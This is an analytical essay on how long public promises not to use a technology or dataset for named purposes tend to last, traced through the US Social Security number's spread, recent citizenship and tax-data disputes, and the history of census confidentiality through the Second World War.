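# How long public promises about what a technology will never be used for last

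## What counts as a non-use promise, and how can one tell when it has ended?

A non-use promise is a public statement by whoever controls a technology or a dataset that nobody will use it for a named purpose. Governments have made such promises about identity numbers, census answers and collections of fingerprints and DNA. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have made them about their models. They usually make the promise while people are still deciding whether to accept the technology or dataset, in response to a specific fear, such as that a tax number will turn into an identity card or that the police will read the census forms. Some of these promises have held for decades and others have not. To compare them, we need a rule for which statements count and another for when a promise has ended.

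### Promises, forecasts and safety standards

The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American contract law that courts often follow, defines a promise as an outward sign that someone intends to act or "refrain from acting" in a particular way, made in a way that gives the recipient good reason to see it as a commitment. Open Casebook's *Introduction* reprints the definition. Under it, an undertaking never to do something is as much a promise as an undertaking to act.

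A forecast is weaker than a promise. In *A simple theory of promising*, the philosopher David Owens (2006) imagines someone who predicts that he will join a demonstration. He must be sincere, have reasonable grounds, and warn the others if he learns that he will not be there. Once he has warned them, he may stay at home. If he had promised to come, a warning would not release him. Owens adds that a speaker can announce a firm intention and still decline the obligation by saying "but I'm not promising".

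The official phrase "we have no plans to" works in much the same way. It means only that the speaker does not currently intend to do something, which is weaker than saying that they intend not to do it. In Britain, the minister Feryal Clark told Parliament on 28 April 2025 that the government had no plans for digital identity cards, and on 24 June that it had none for a mandatory digital identity system. On 26 September the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced a national digital ID that workers would need to prove their right to work. Whether or not Clark's answers were candid, they did not rule this out. *Digital ID*, on the website Beyond the Vote, argues that they misled Parliament, because the department met digital-identity firms in May and July. That evidence is thin, since the department had announced a different digital credential in January, which could explain the meetings. The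 website also acknowledges that a junior minister may not have foreseen the September decision.

A later answer did set a limit. On 12 December 2025 another minister, Ian Murray, wrote that digital ID would "only be mandatory" for people going through a right-to-work check, as Parallel Parliament's *Proof of Identity* (2025) records. A later government could have broken that promise, but in July 2026 a spokesperson for the incoming prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that Burnham would shelve the scheme, according to an AFP report in New Vision, *UK's next PM scraps digital ID scheme* (2026). If the system is never built, there is no way to measure how long the promise would have lasted.

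The legal scholar Patrick Atiyah holds that a promise is valid whenever the speaker behaves in a way that others can reasonably take as a sign of an intention to be bound. His test, which is close to the Restatement's, is the one that can be applied to public promises, because nobody outside a ministry can inspect the intention behind a statement that several officials drafted, and people rely on its wording when they hand over their data. Owens disagrees with Atiyah and argues that the speaker must mean to take on an obligation, so nobody can promise by accident. His counterexample is a bridegroom who believes that his wedding is only a rehearsal, with a stand-in for the bride; surely he has not bound himself to the stand-in. I find this persuasive for the bridegroom, but less so for a ministry's public statements.

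The promise must also be specific enough to check. In their study of election promises, *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2016) count a commitment as a pledge only if it has enough detail for a researcher to test whether the party fulfilled it. But in experiments with around 6,000 people in the United States, Britain and Denmark, *When Is A Pledge A Pledge?* (2021) found that people treat a statement as a promise if it seems sincere and realistic, whether or not anyone can check it. "We will always respect your privacy" may therefore sound like a promise to most people, but no one could say when it ended, whereas it is possible to date the end of "We will not give these records to the police."

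A safety standard also differs from a non-use promise because it sets a condition on how well a system must work. For example, it might require that cameras misread fewer than one number plate in ten thousand, or that a developer test a model before releasing it. Better engineering can satisfy a safety standard, but it has no bearing on a non-use promise, which rules out a purpose however well the technology serves it.

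### Function creep and purpose limitation

Non-use promises respond to what scholars call function creep, the gradual spread of a technology or dataset beyond the purpose that justified its introduction. The sociologist Gary Marx (1989) described an early version of the idea in a newspaper column, *Now the Techno-Snoopers Want to Get Into Our Genes*, which warned of "surveillance creep" as American states were planning their first DNA databases. He pointed to video cameras that had moved from prisons into offices and shopping malls, and to the FBI's criminal histories, which by then were used mostly to check job applicants. He suggested that once a system exists, each extension costs less per person and sets a precedent for the next, while interest groups lobby for more. He gave these cases as illustrations and did not count how many systems had stayed within their limits.

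The Dutch legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops remarks in *The concept of function creep* (2021) that hundreds of publications a year used the term, but nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. He defines function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative", and therefore disputable, change in the "proper activity" of a system that processes data. The "proper activity" is roughly what the system is supposed to be for. A change is imperceptibly transformative when each step looks like a little more of the same but the result is a different kind of system. Koops argues that creep differs from ordinary innovation because people have not sufficiently acknowledged the change as a transformation that needs discussion.

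On this definition, function creep and the end of a non-use promise overlap but are not the same. If a parliament debates a new use of a database for a year and then openly votes for it, the promise has ended with little function creep. In other cases, the feared use was intended from the start. *Digital identity architectures* (2023) makes this point about surveillance through identity systems and gives Mexico's mandatory biometrics of 2012 as an example.

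In an essay for the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, Kornweitz objects that Koops and others treat function creep as a deviation. Kornweitz argues that the possibility of adding functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems, and that creep is how they operate. *Digital identity architectures* offers a practical reason to take the objection seriously: outsiders find it hard to constrain what an organisation does with data it has already collected. If Kornweitz is right, promises that last are the ones that need explaining. But only a record of actual promises can show how strong the tendency towards creep is.

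European data protection law addresses function creep with a general rule called purpose limitation. An organisation must specify why it is collecting personal data, and may not process them further in a way that is incompatible with that purpose. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) lists three gaps in the rule under the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law: an exemption for scientific research, a provision that statistical uses do not count as incompatible, and the option of asking people to consent to a new use. The word "incompatible" is also open to interpretation. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) observes that, under the directive that preceded the regulation, firms had some leeway to claim that a new purpose was close enough to the old one, and might even have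 tried to pass off predictive modelling for advertising as statistics. It still says the rule has some power to protect people against unexpected uses.

Purpose limitation prohibits any use incompatible with the purpose for which data was collected, without listing those uses. A non-use promise is narrower and more exact because it names the use it rules out. An official who wants to give toll records to the police can argue that this is compatible with the original purpose, but cannot argue that a promise of "never to the police" allows it.

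### The forms a promise takes

The same non-use promise can appear in a minister's statement or in a constitution, and the difference is what it takes to undo it. The forms below are ordered from weakest to strongest.

| Form | What holds it in place | What undoing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken assurance | The speaker's reputation | Saying something else |
| Published policy | Reputation, and a text that critics can quote | Publishing a new version |
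| Contract | A legal remedy for the other party | Renegotiating it, or letting it expire |
| Statute | Courts, which can stop officials and companies | A later vote of the legislature |
| Constitutional right | Courts, which can also strike down new statutes | A constitutional amendment, or a new reading by the courts |
| Technical design | The system's inability to do the thing | Rebuilding the system or collecting new data |

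A rule is entrenched when changing it takes more than an ordinary decision by the body that made it. A constitutional right is the clearest legal example. A statute makes a promise harder for the ministry that runs the system to drop, but hardly protects it from a parliament that has changed its mind. The ranking of these arrangements by strength is rough in places. A contract may outlive the government that signed it, but it mainly protects its parties, who often don't include the people whose data are at stake.

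Technical design belongs at the bottom of the table only where the system lacks the capability. A camera that erases the number plate as soon as the driver has paid is of no use to a murder inquiry. A system that stores every plate under encryption and unlocks it on a court order still has the capability, so its limit is legal. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a design for tracing AI agents in China to the people responsible for them. It acknowledges that, under its own scheme, an authority with the power to trace agents in cases of serious crime may later trace them for administrative infractions, civil disputes or routine surveillance. The legal restriction helps only while the law stays narrow, and no protocol can keep it narrow.

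### The ways a promise ends

The end of a promise is easiest to date when the body that made it publicly withdraws it, because the withdrawal is dated. A later law can also override a promise without mentioning it, for example by giving the police access to any record that a public body holds. The old wording then stays in the original statute, and anyone who reads only that statute will think the promise still holds.

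Adding an exception leaves most of the promise intact. The records, for example, stay closed except to murder inquiries or in a national emergency. Whether this ends the promise is debatable, because the exception may remain the only one for decades or may be followed by many others.

Companies can also drop a promise by deleting a sentence from a web page without announcing it. Unless the company kept a dated history of its changes, outsiders must compare archived copies, and may learn only that the sentence disappeared between the dates of two copies.

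A promise can also lose its meaning without any change in its wording. The British government made a commitment on income tax with the phrase "working people" as a caveat, and the Treasury later told the fact-checking charity Full Fact that it was defining the phrase by the taxes in people's payslips. The government then announced higher tax rates on income from savings, dividends and property. Full Fact's *Gov Tracker* (2026) rated the pledge "Unclear or disputed" because, on a broader definition, some working people will pay more. Words such as "surveillance" or "weapon" in a technology promise can likewise be defined after the promise is made.

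Sometimes a company sells its database or goes bankrupt, and the new owner never made the promise that persuaded people to hand over their data. Whether the promise binds the new owner depends on its form. A spoken assurance probably does not, but a statute covering the data generally does.

In a secret breach, somebody does what the promise forbids while it is still in force and officials may still be repeating it. The public learns of the breach years later, if ever.

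### Three dates and an invented example

No single date captures all these endings, so it is better to record three events. The first exception is when someone with authority first officially allowed a use that the promise had ruled out. The formal end is when the responsible body repealed, deleted or replaced the promise. A known breach is a use that broke the promise while it was officially in force, and it needs both the date it happened and the date it became public.

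Suppose a government puts cameras over its motorways to read number plates, and promises to use the images for billing only. (The example is invented, although Germany has a real statute restricting the use of toll data.) In year 2 an intelligence service secretly copies some of the images to follow a suspect. In year 3 parliament, knowing nothing of this, opens the images to murder inquiries. In year 8 it repeals the promise altogether. In year 12 a court case brings the secret copying to light. What an observer can find out depends on when the observer looks:

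| Year of looking | First exception | Formal end | Known breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None yet | None yet | None |
| 5 | Year 3 | None yet | None |
| 10 | Year 3 | Year 8 | None |
| 13 | Year 3 | Year 8 | Year 2, public in year 12 |

The promise lasted eight years if we count how long the rule stood in law, three if we count how long billing remained the only permitted use, and two if we count how long the cameras were in fact used only for billing. All three answers are correct, and people who quote different ones may agree on every fact and disagree only about what it means for a promise to last. The answer also depends on the use one has in mind, since "billing only" ruled out selling the images to advertisers as well, and that part of the promise held until year 8.

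The ten years between the copying and its discovery in year 12 show how long a breach can stay hidden, not how long the promise lasted. During those years, a careful historian would have dated the first departure from the promise a year too late. An observer in year 1 can't yet tell how long the promise will last, since it has lasted at least a year and may last another fifty. Averages over many promises need a special method for such unfinished cases.

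### Why broken promises leave more evidence

Müller (2020), in *Newspapers focus at least twice as much on broken than on fulfilled promises*, examined more than 430,000 statements about political commitments from 22 newspapers in Australia, Canada, Ireland and the United Kingdom, covering 1979 to 2017. All 22 newspapers reported broken promises more often than fulfilled ones. The average ratio was 2 to 2.5, and the ratio for *The Sun* and the *Daily Mirror* was 3.5 to 4.

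The imbalance does not reflect how parties behave. Royed, Thomson and colleagues (2017) checked over 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries and found that many parties that enter government are highly likely to fulfil their promises. Yet in 31 of 33 countries in an international survey that Thomson and colleagues cite, more people disagreed than agreed that members of parliament try to keep their election promises.

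These studies concern election pledges, and the problem is probably worse for non-use promises. When a government keeps a promise to build a hospital, newspapers can report the opening. Keeping a non-use promise produces no event to report. Even a deliberate refusal to extend a system's use leaves little trace. Marx mentions that the FBI's director, William Sessions, had recently turned down a proposal to add people who were only under suspicion to the bureau's automated criminal records system. If he had accepted it, there would have been a new policy to cite and people with reason to sue.

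Any collection of famous cases will therefore contain too many failures. Secrecy has the opposite effect, because it hides failures. Some promises that now seem intact may already have been broken in secret, as the toll camera promise had been in year 2, and nobody can say how many.

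## What happened to promises that identity numbers would have only one use?

When the US government introduced the Social Security number, it made a promise about the records behind the number but none about the number itself. Many Americans have nevertheless believed that the law once reserved the number for Social Security, the federal pension scheme, and that the government later broke its word. The card seemed to confirm this, since for 26 years it carried the words "Not for identification".

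### A number for recording wages

The Social Security Act of 1935 taxed wages and offered pensions based on each worker's earnings. The new Social Security Board therefore needed a separate account for each of about 26 million workers, and names were not enough to tell them apart. *The Story of the Social Security Number* (2009), a history in the journal of the Board's successor, the Social Security Administration, reports that New Yorkers named Fred Smith had formed a company to work out which of them creditors were looking for. Some government agencies used fingerprints, but the public associated those with crime, and the Board settled on a nine-digit number.

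The Social Security Act does not mention a number. The number first appeared in a tax regulation of 5 November 1936, which required workers to apply for one and give it to their employers. Registration began just after an election in which the Republican candidate, Alf Landon, had campaigned against the scheme and employers had put leaflets opposing it in pay envelopes. Workers wanted to know who would read their application forms, which asked for their age, sex, colour, birthplace and employer. The Board replied in a series of press releases that it would keep the answers confidential, and that only government employees who needed them for their duties under the Act would have access. In June 1937 it made this pledge its first regulation.

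This was a full non-use promise, but it covered only the information that the Board collected and held. In 1973 a federal advisory committee on automated personal data systems concluded, in *The Social Security Number as a Standard Universal Identifier*, that no law had ever forbidden other uses of the number.

The Board was also the first to extend the number's use, on 15 January 1937, ten weeks after the tax regulation. The states were setting up unemployment insurance and had to keep track of workers too, and the Board decided that every state should use its number so that none would have to devise its own. Some employers then began to prefer applicants who already had a number, and within months the Board was issuing one to anybody who asked.

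### The order of 1943 and the tax decision of 1961

In 1943 the Civil Service Commission wanted to give every federal employee a number. President Franklin Roosevelt responded with Executive Order 9397, which required any federal agency setting up a new system of permanent account numbers for individuals to use only Social Security numbers. The stated reason was that the government should economize and "avoid the unnecessary establishment of additional systems".

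The order also let any agency that adopted the number request the name and identifying data behind it, and required the Board to provide them. This was an exception to the 1936 pledge, because those agencies' staff had no duties under the Social Security Act. Roosevelt did tell them to keep the information confidential.

The order had almost no effect for 18 years. Most civil servants were outside the Social Security scheme and had no number, and the Commission could not get the money to pay for issuing them numbers. Other agencies saw no reason to replace record systems that worked, according to a staff paper quoted in *The Social Security Number*, a 2014 legal history by the Congressional Research Service.

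In 1961 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, decided to identify taxpayers by their Social Security numbers, and Congress amended the tax code to allow it. As a by-product of the tax programme, the Civil Service Commission could also use the numbers to identify its employees, and it began doing so that November. The Veterans Administration adopted the number for hospital records in 1966, and the armed forces replaced their service numbers with it in 1969.

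### Was the legend on the card a broken promise?

The first Social Security cards did not carry the legend "For Social Security Purposes Not For Identification", which the Social Security Administration's *Version History* of the card dates to January 1946. The Administration changed the first half to "For Social Security and Tax Purposes" in September 1961 and dropped the legend in January 1972.

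Many people read the legend as a promise that the number would never become a general identifier, and this reading has some merit. Atiyah holds that a promise depends on what people can reasonably take from the words. If he is right, it matters that so many people read the legend this way. The 1973 committee thought the legend might be one source of the belief that the law forbade other uses. The first half of the legend also states a purpose, and a careful reader could infer that there would be no others.

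The Administration could hardly have been promising to prevent other uses of the Social Security number. By January 1946, the states had been using it for unemployment insurance for nine years, and a presidential order had required federal agencies for more than two years to prefer it over any new number of their own.

The Congressional Research Service reads the legend as a warning that nobody had to prove their identity to get a card. The 1973 committee likewise read it as a notice that a card alone did not establish who the bearer was. This fits the Administration's practice. It took applicants at their word until November 1971, and it did not start asking all of them for evidence of identity until May 1978. In one case, in 1938, a wallet manufacturer in Lockport, New York, put a sample card in its wallets, printed with the real number of an executive's secretary. Many buyers assumed the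 number was now theirs, and 5,755 people were using it in 1943, the peak year.

A bank clerk who accepted such a card as proof of identity would have been making a mistake, as the legend on the card indicated. The legend would have been just as true if every agency in the country had filed its records under the number. It was more likely a warning about the card than a promise about the number, judging by the dates and by how people obtained cards.

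The half of the legend that named a purpose, "For Social Security Purposes", is harder to defend. It stood alone for less than 16 years, and the Administration printed different cards when the government wanted to use the number for tax. Even if those words count as a promise, they were inaccurate on the day they first appeared.

### The attempt to stop the spread

In 1971 a Social Security Administration task force advised the agency to take a "cautious and conservative" position and do nothing to promote the Social Security number as an identifier. The following year Congress nevertheless directed the agency's parent department to issue numbers to everyone who applied for or received federally funded benefits. The 1973 committee complained that this provision was a technical clause in a law of 165 printed pages, and that Congress had held no public hearings on it.

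The committee was most concerned about what it called a standard universal identifier, a label unique to each person that all kinds of organisations use to link their records. The Social Security number did not quite qualify. More than 4.2 million people had two or more numbers, and because the number contained no check digit, a clerk who mistyped it would often produce another that looked valid. But the committee thought the number was gradually becoming a universal identifier. Few people had proposed one outright, yet officials and companies were making separate decisions that, "taken collectively", were likely to create one. The committee recommended that the country have no such identifier until safeguards against the abuse of linked records had proved effective.

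*Recommendations Regarding Use of the Social Security Number*, another chapter of the same report, proposes a legal right to withhold the number from anyone whom a federal statute does not specifically authorise to ask for it, and to seek redress if withholding it leads to the loss of a benefit or service. Under its proposals, an employer or bank that had to collect the number for a federal purpose should not use it for anything else without consent. The Social Security Administration should not run a programme to issue numbers to children before they reach ninth grade, at about 14.

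Congress adopted part of this in the Privacy Act of 1974. Section 7 forbids federal, state and local agencies from denying people a right or benefit because they refuse to disclose their Social Security number. An agency may still require the number if a federal statute mandates its disclosure, so Congress can authorize new uses by passing a law. An agency may also require it for a record system that was operating before 1975, if a statute or regulation from before that year made people disclose the number to verify their identity. Private companies could still ask for the number and turn away customers who refused.

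Congress readily authorised other uses of the Social Security number. In 1976 it allowed the states to demand the number for taxes, welfare, driving licences and vehicle registration. The Privacy Protection Study Commission, a federal body that examined the effect of this law and the Privacy Act of 1974, found that together they had "essentially preserved the status quo".

Later statutes allowed or required officials to collect the numbers of food stamp households (1977), adults in families applying for school lunches (1981), borrowers from federal loan programmes (1982), blood donors (1988), potential jurors (1994) and professional boxers (1996). Some extensions came in small steps, as with the tax rules for children. From 1986 a parent who listed a dependant aged five or over on a tax return had to give the child's number. Congress lowered the age to two in 1988 and to one in 1990, then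 in 1994 extended the rule to every dependant for whom a taxpayer claimed an exemption.

In 1973 the committee opposed numbering children when they started school, because that would be "a very significant further step" towards a universal identifier. Tax and banking rules later made parents want a number for their children early, so in 1987 the Administration began to let them request one when they registered a birth. By 2009 more than 90 percent of parents did, though no law requires babies to have a number.

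The committee's plan probably would not have prevented this even if Congress had adopted all of it. The right to refuse would have bound agencies, companies and states, but any federal statute could override it, and most of the later extensions were federal statutes. The committee only advised Congress to be "sparing" and to hold well-advertised hearings first, so the limit was not entrenched against the body most likely to loosen it. The limit would probably have made more difference to businesses, which Congress left out.

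### Citizenship checks and immigration enforcement

The most recent extension concerns citizenship. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs SAVE, which Congress created in 1986 so that officials could check the immigration status of noncitizens applying for certain benefits. In *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, described how SAVE has changed. For nearly four decades, officials looked up one person at a time, usually by an immigration number, and DHS searched mainly its own files, which included no immigration files on people born in the United States.

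In March 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to help election officials check voters' citizenship, and told the Social Security Administration to make its records available. A state can now upload a list of voters with their full or partial Social Security numbers to DHS, which passes it to the Administration. The Administration checks the list against its records and reports whether they show each person as a citizen. If the state supplied only part of a number and the Administration finds a match, it sends DHS all nine digits.

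The Administration has information on citizenship largely because it tightened its checks on applicants in the 1970s to protect the number from fraud. It warned that this information is accurate for its own programmes but may be out of date when others use it later. Someone who obtained a number as a foreigner and then became a citizen never had to tell the Administration. When Texas ran its voter list through the system, it announced 2,724 "potential noncitizens", and county officials later confirmed that at least 578 of them (21 percent) were citizens. *Supreme Court revives DHS use of flawed immigration database for voter purges* (Knutson, 2026) cites these figures from the state's own announcements, though its publisher, Democracy Docket, is openly hostile to the scheme.

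In its request to the Supreme Court to keep SAVE running, the government responds that the system never declares anyone a noncitizen. It says SAVE reports only that it cannot confirm citizenship, and the state then asks the voter for proof (Sauer (2026), in *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court*). The government adds that SAVE was processing more than a million requests a day. But the D.C. Circuit pointed out that Texas had cancelled the registrations of some citizens whom federal records misclassified.

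The League of Women Voters, a civic group, sued in September 2025 together with a privacy organisation and individual citizens. On 22 June 2026 a district court ruled the modified system unlawful, and DHS switched it off. DHS then restored some features for Florida, Indiana, Iowa and Ohio, because a judge in Florida was enforcing an earlier settlement with those states. On 4 September the appeals court voted two to one against suspending the June ruling. On 25 September the Supreme Court suspended it, with three justices dissenting (*Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters*, 2026). The order allows the system to operate until the appeals are over, but does not settle whether it is lawful.

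Much of the dispute is about a 1990 confidentiality rule. It forbids officials to disclose Social Security numbers and related records that they obtain or maintain under any law "enacted on or after October 1, 1990". Sauer argues that the rule does not apply because the Administration collects the numbers under a much older law. He also relies on a 1996 statute that requires DHS to answer states' questions about citizenship and, in his view, overrides other restrictions. The appeals court held that the government had raised the first argument too late and, in any case, had not shown that the argument was likely to succeed. If Sauer is right, the 1990 rule has the same weakness as the Privacy Act, since it exempts arrangements that already existed when Congress passed it.

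The plaintiffs also rely on an older confidentiality section of the Social Security Act. The 1973 committee named that section, along with the Board's first regulation, as the law governing access to Social Security data. The district court did not need to rule on it. A provision that descends from the Board's 1936 pledge to anxious workers is therefore still part of the case 90 years later.

After the Watergate scandal exposed abuses of taxpayers' information under President Richard Nixon, Congress barred the IRS from sharing tax records with other agencies except on strict conditions. In July 2025 the IRS began processing requests from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people, for the last known addresses of up to 1.28 million people. The law required ICE to supply an address for each taxpayer first. But Raymond (2026) reports in *IRS under Trump unlawfully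 shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* that the IRS accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even one that was not a real postcode.

In November 2025, a district judge blocked the IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE (Bramwell, 2026, *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*). By then the IRS had handed over 47,289 records. A unanimous appeals court upheld the block on 8 September 2026. The administration had complained that the block hindered law enforcement, and Judge Cornelia Pillard answered that this was "a gripe with Congress, not the court". The block is a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before final judgment, so Law360's *DC Circ. Affirms Injunction Against IRS-ICE Data Sharing* reports a finding that the arrangement *likely* violates the law.

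The table dates the American promises and limits by the three events defined in the previous section.

| Promise or limit | Made | First exception | Known breach | Formal end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only staff with duties under the Social Security Act may see application details | 1936, by the Social Security Board | 1943, for federal agencies that adopted the number | None established | None clearly dated; a statute now governs disclosure |
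| Agencies may not deny a benefit to someone who withholds the number | 1974, by Congress | 1974, in the Act itself | Courts have ordered some agencies to comply | None |
| Numbers and records obtained under laws passed from October 1990 stay confidential | 1990, by Congress | In dispute | Alleged from 2025; appeal pending | None |
| The IRS does not share tax information with other agencies | After Watergate, by Congress | Conditions in the law itself | 2025, on the courts' preliminary view | None |

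The second and third columns suggest that two of the four promises had exceptions from the first day, and that the 1936 pledge went about seven years without one. The exception then made to that pledge was little used until the 1960s. The last column alone would give the impression that all four promises had survived.

### Why agencies borrow a number

Officials who extended the use of the Social Security number nearly always justified it by saying that the number already existed. The Board wanted to spare the states from devising their own systems, and Roosevelt cited economy. By 1973, the advisory committee found, even organisations that needed an identifier for only one system were likely to choose the number "because it is available".

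This reason gets stronger as more people have Social Security numbers. If an agency has to identify *N* people and issuing a number costs *c* per person, a system of its own costs *cN*. If a share *s* of those people already have a Social Security number, using that number means paying only for the rest, which costs *c*(1 − *s*)*N* and saves *csN*. Each new use also gives more people a reason to get a number, which raises *s* and makes borrowing cheaper for the next agency.

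Marx's suggestion that each extension of a system costs less per person than the last fits the timing better than the idea that official permission was enough. The Civil Service Commission had permission from 1943, but most of its employees had no number and it would have had to pay for theirs. It went ahead in 1961, when the tax programme was issuing numbers anyway. The spread of computers in the 1960s also mattered, because a machine needs a unique key to match one file with another.

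The same reasoning applies to SAVE, which reuses records rather than numbers. Without the files the Social Security Administration already had, DHS would have had to compile its own on most of the population to check the citizenship of people born in the United States.

The calculation leaves out other people's losses. Once hospitals, universities and banks all used the number, a thief who learned it could impersonate its owner, and the agency that had saved money by adopting it did not bear the loss. The 1973 committee encountered this problem when its members entered a government building for a Saturday meeting by giving their names and Social Security numbers over the telephone to a guard who could not see them. The committee remarked that someone else could easily have got in, because some organisations printed their employees' numbers in published rosters.

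No single step looked like the creation of a national identity number. A rule that extended tax reporting from two-year-olds to one-year-olds was hardly worth campaigning against, and Congress openly passed most of the rules that expanded the number's use. Legislators voted on dozens of uses without ever voting on whether the country should have a universal identifier, which is close to what Koops means by an imperceptible transformation.

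The government has withdrawn the number from some uses. In 2004 Congress banned it from the face of driving licences, and in 2008 President George W. Bush amended Roosevelt's order to make agencies' use of the number optional. But agencies had adopted the number because it saved money, which also made it expensive to give up. The agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older people, estimated in 2006 that replacing the number as its identifier would cost over $300 million. By 2012 its estimate for taking the number off the cards was as high as $845 million. Congress's auditors suggested cheaper methods, but in September 2013 they reported that the agency still had not begun the computer project it needed.

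## How well has the promise of census confidentiality held?

The US Census Bureau promises to use people's answers only to produce statistics, and never to show them to tax inspectors, the police or immigration officers. A statute has protected individuals' answers since 1929, except from 1942 to 1947. Congress suspended the protection during the Second World War, and while it was suspended the Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans.

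### From public lists to a presidential promise

From 1790 to 1840, the law required American census takers to post their returns in two public places so that people could correct mistakes. The Census Bureau's own history, *Census Confidentiality and Privacy*, shows that business owners got the first assurances of confidentiality. In 1840 Congress told census takers to treat answers about manufacturing as "strictly confidential". The census law of 1890 forbade them to disclose any information, but let local officials buy lists of residents, with their age, birthplace and race, for 25 cents per hundred names.

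Businesses were the first to have their census returns protected because they had the most to fear from other parts of the government. In the early 1900s, a federal agency that investigated monopolies asked to see manufacturers' returns. According to *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data* (2009), by the historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer, the Census Bureau's director refused a direct order from his own minister to hand them over, and the cabinet sided with the director. For the 1910 census, Congress wrote the cabinet's position into law, but only for businesses. Anderson and Seltzer have done most of the archival work on this subject.

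In a proclamation of 15 March 1910, President William Howard Taft assured individuals that the census had nothing to do with taxation, army or jury service, school attendance, immigration or the enforcement of any law, "nor can any person be harmed in any way by furnishing the information required". He named the uses he ruled out, so anyone could check whether the government kept the promise.

The first exception came seven years later, after the United States had entered the First World War. Officials wanted to know the ages of men who had not registered for the draft. A government legal opinion of 26 June 1917 allowed the Bureau's director to give draft officials names and ages, on the ground that this did not appear to harm anyone. The Bureau supplied many transcripts to draft boards and the Justice Department, especially for men under arrest for draft evasion. It also gave some to men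 who were unsure of their own age.

Officials correctly argued that Taft's proclamation did not have the force of law. On its website, the Census Bureau now attributes the loss of protection in both world wars to changes in federal law. For the first war, this explanation is hard to reconcile with the Bureau's longer history, because the 1910 census law had never protected individuals' answers.

In 1920 the Justice Department also wanted citizenship answers from Toledo, Ohio, for deportation cases, and a second legal opinion again left the decision to the director. In 1922 the director, William Steuart, admitted that the Bureau was "regularly furnishing" children's ages to the tax authority, which was enforcing a tax on firms that used child labour. Within 12 years, officials had permitted uses in three of the areas that Taft had ruled out: the army, immigration and taxation.

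### The 1929 law and the campaign to suspend it

In 1929, with the Bureau's support, Congress extended to individuals the protection businesses already had. The new section, quoted in Anderson and Seltzer's *Discussion* (2006), restricted the answers to statistical use, let only sworn employees examine them, and banned publications that would identify anyone. It also provided that "in no case" should the information be "used to the detriment of the person or persons to whom such information relates".

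The law made a difference almost at once. In 1930 the Women's Bureau, another federal agency, asked for the names, addresses and occupations of women in Rochester, New York. The Attorney General ruled that the Census Bureau could not release them. The FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, later complained of many outright refusals, including one in a case involving a Japanese American.

In late 1939 the Justice Department drafted a bill to open individual census answers to the FBI and military intelligence. The Census Bureau's director, William Lane Austin, led the opposition. President Franklin Roosevelt's administration dropped the bill early in 1940, because it would have discouraged people from answering that year's census and been awkward before an election.

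After the election the administration forced Austin to retire and replaced him with J. C. Capt. Within days Capt was working with the Commerce Secretary on a new bill. The Senate passed it in August 1941, but a suspicious House committee held it up. A few days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December, Capt proposed an executive order to get around the law. That failed too, and the budget director refused to put the change into the administration's war powers bill. Capt then arranged for the proposal to reach the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee as an amendment on 4 February 1942. It became section 1402 of the Second War Powers Act, which took effect in late March.

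Section 1402 let the Commerce Secretary give any record the department held to any government agency "for use in connection with the conduct of the war". This included existing records, so it applied to everyone who had answered the 1940 census under the old rule. The *New York Times* reported at the time that the committee had voted to "take back the promise it made in 1940".

Capt's memoranda and congressional records of the time are strong evidence that the Bureau's leadership sought this change. But the Bureau had fought the same idea under Austin two years earlier. Replacing one official was enough to turn the Bureau from the promise's main defender into its main opponent. The 1929 law still slowed the change. Suspending it took more than two years, a new director and an attack on the United States, whereas officials had overridden Taft's proclamation with a legal opinion.

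### What Anderson and Seltzer found

By 2000 Anderson and Seltzer had shown that the Bureau gave the army totals of Japanese Americans by neighbourhood. They suspected that the Bureau had also supplied records about identifiable individuals (microdata), but they found no correspondence about this in its archived records. Requests between departments had to pass through the Chief Clerk of the Commerce Department, so Anderson and Seltzer searched that office's files at the National Archives.

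In a request dated 4 August 1943, Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau asked for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington, D.C. area. Scientific American's *Confirmed* (2007) reports that the Census Bureau complied within seven days and that its memos bore the initials of its director, J. C. Capt. The list had 79 names, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In 1943, Census released Japanese Americans' data* (2007).

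The request was made for the Secret Service, then part of the Treasury, which was investigating threats against Roosevelt. In March 1942 a man on a train to the Manzanar internment camp had allegedly told another passenger that they ought to have the "guts" to kill the president. By August 1943, 17 months later, the man was in a mental hospital with schizophrenia. Even if the threat had been serious, he was already in custody, and the list named people in a city on the other side of the country.

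Seltzer thinks the quick reply suggests a "well-established path" and earlier disclosures of the same kind. This is plausible, but a list of 79 people in one area may not have needed much of a routine. The records of business data are firmer evidence of routine. Anderson and Seltzer documented nine episodes between August 1942 and November 1945. In one, the Treasury obtained lists of shops to send them war bond posters. In others, agencies received production figures for individual factories. A budget official also mentioned in letters at least 31 requests in the first 96 days after Roosevelt issued the rules for section 1402. At that rate there would have been about 600 over the five years, though requests may well have peaked early in the war.

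Seltzer's employer, Fordham University, reported that the Bureau had also given the FBI information about other people in the 1940 census. But Anderson and Seltzer did not find that the Bureau supplied names for the West Coast removals, and in 2007 they could not say whether anyone on the Washington list had come under surveillance. They did not examine every relevant archive and believe the Chief Clerk's files are incomplete.

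### Names, totals and the law

People often confuse the Washington list with the Bureau's part in the West Coast removals. In early 1942 the Bureau sent a statistician, Calvert Dedrick, to California to help the army. Dedrick obtained a duplicate set of punch cards on Japanese Americans and used it to produce totals for areas as small as a city block. A later director, Vincent Barabba, wrote in 1980 that a government report had called census data the most important single source for the evacuation.

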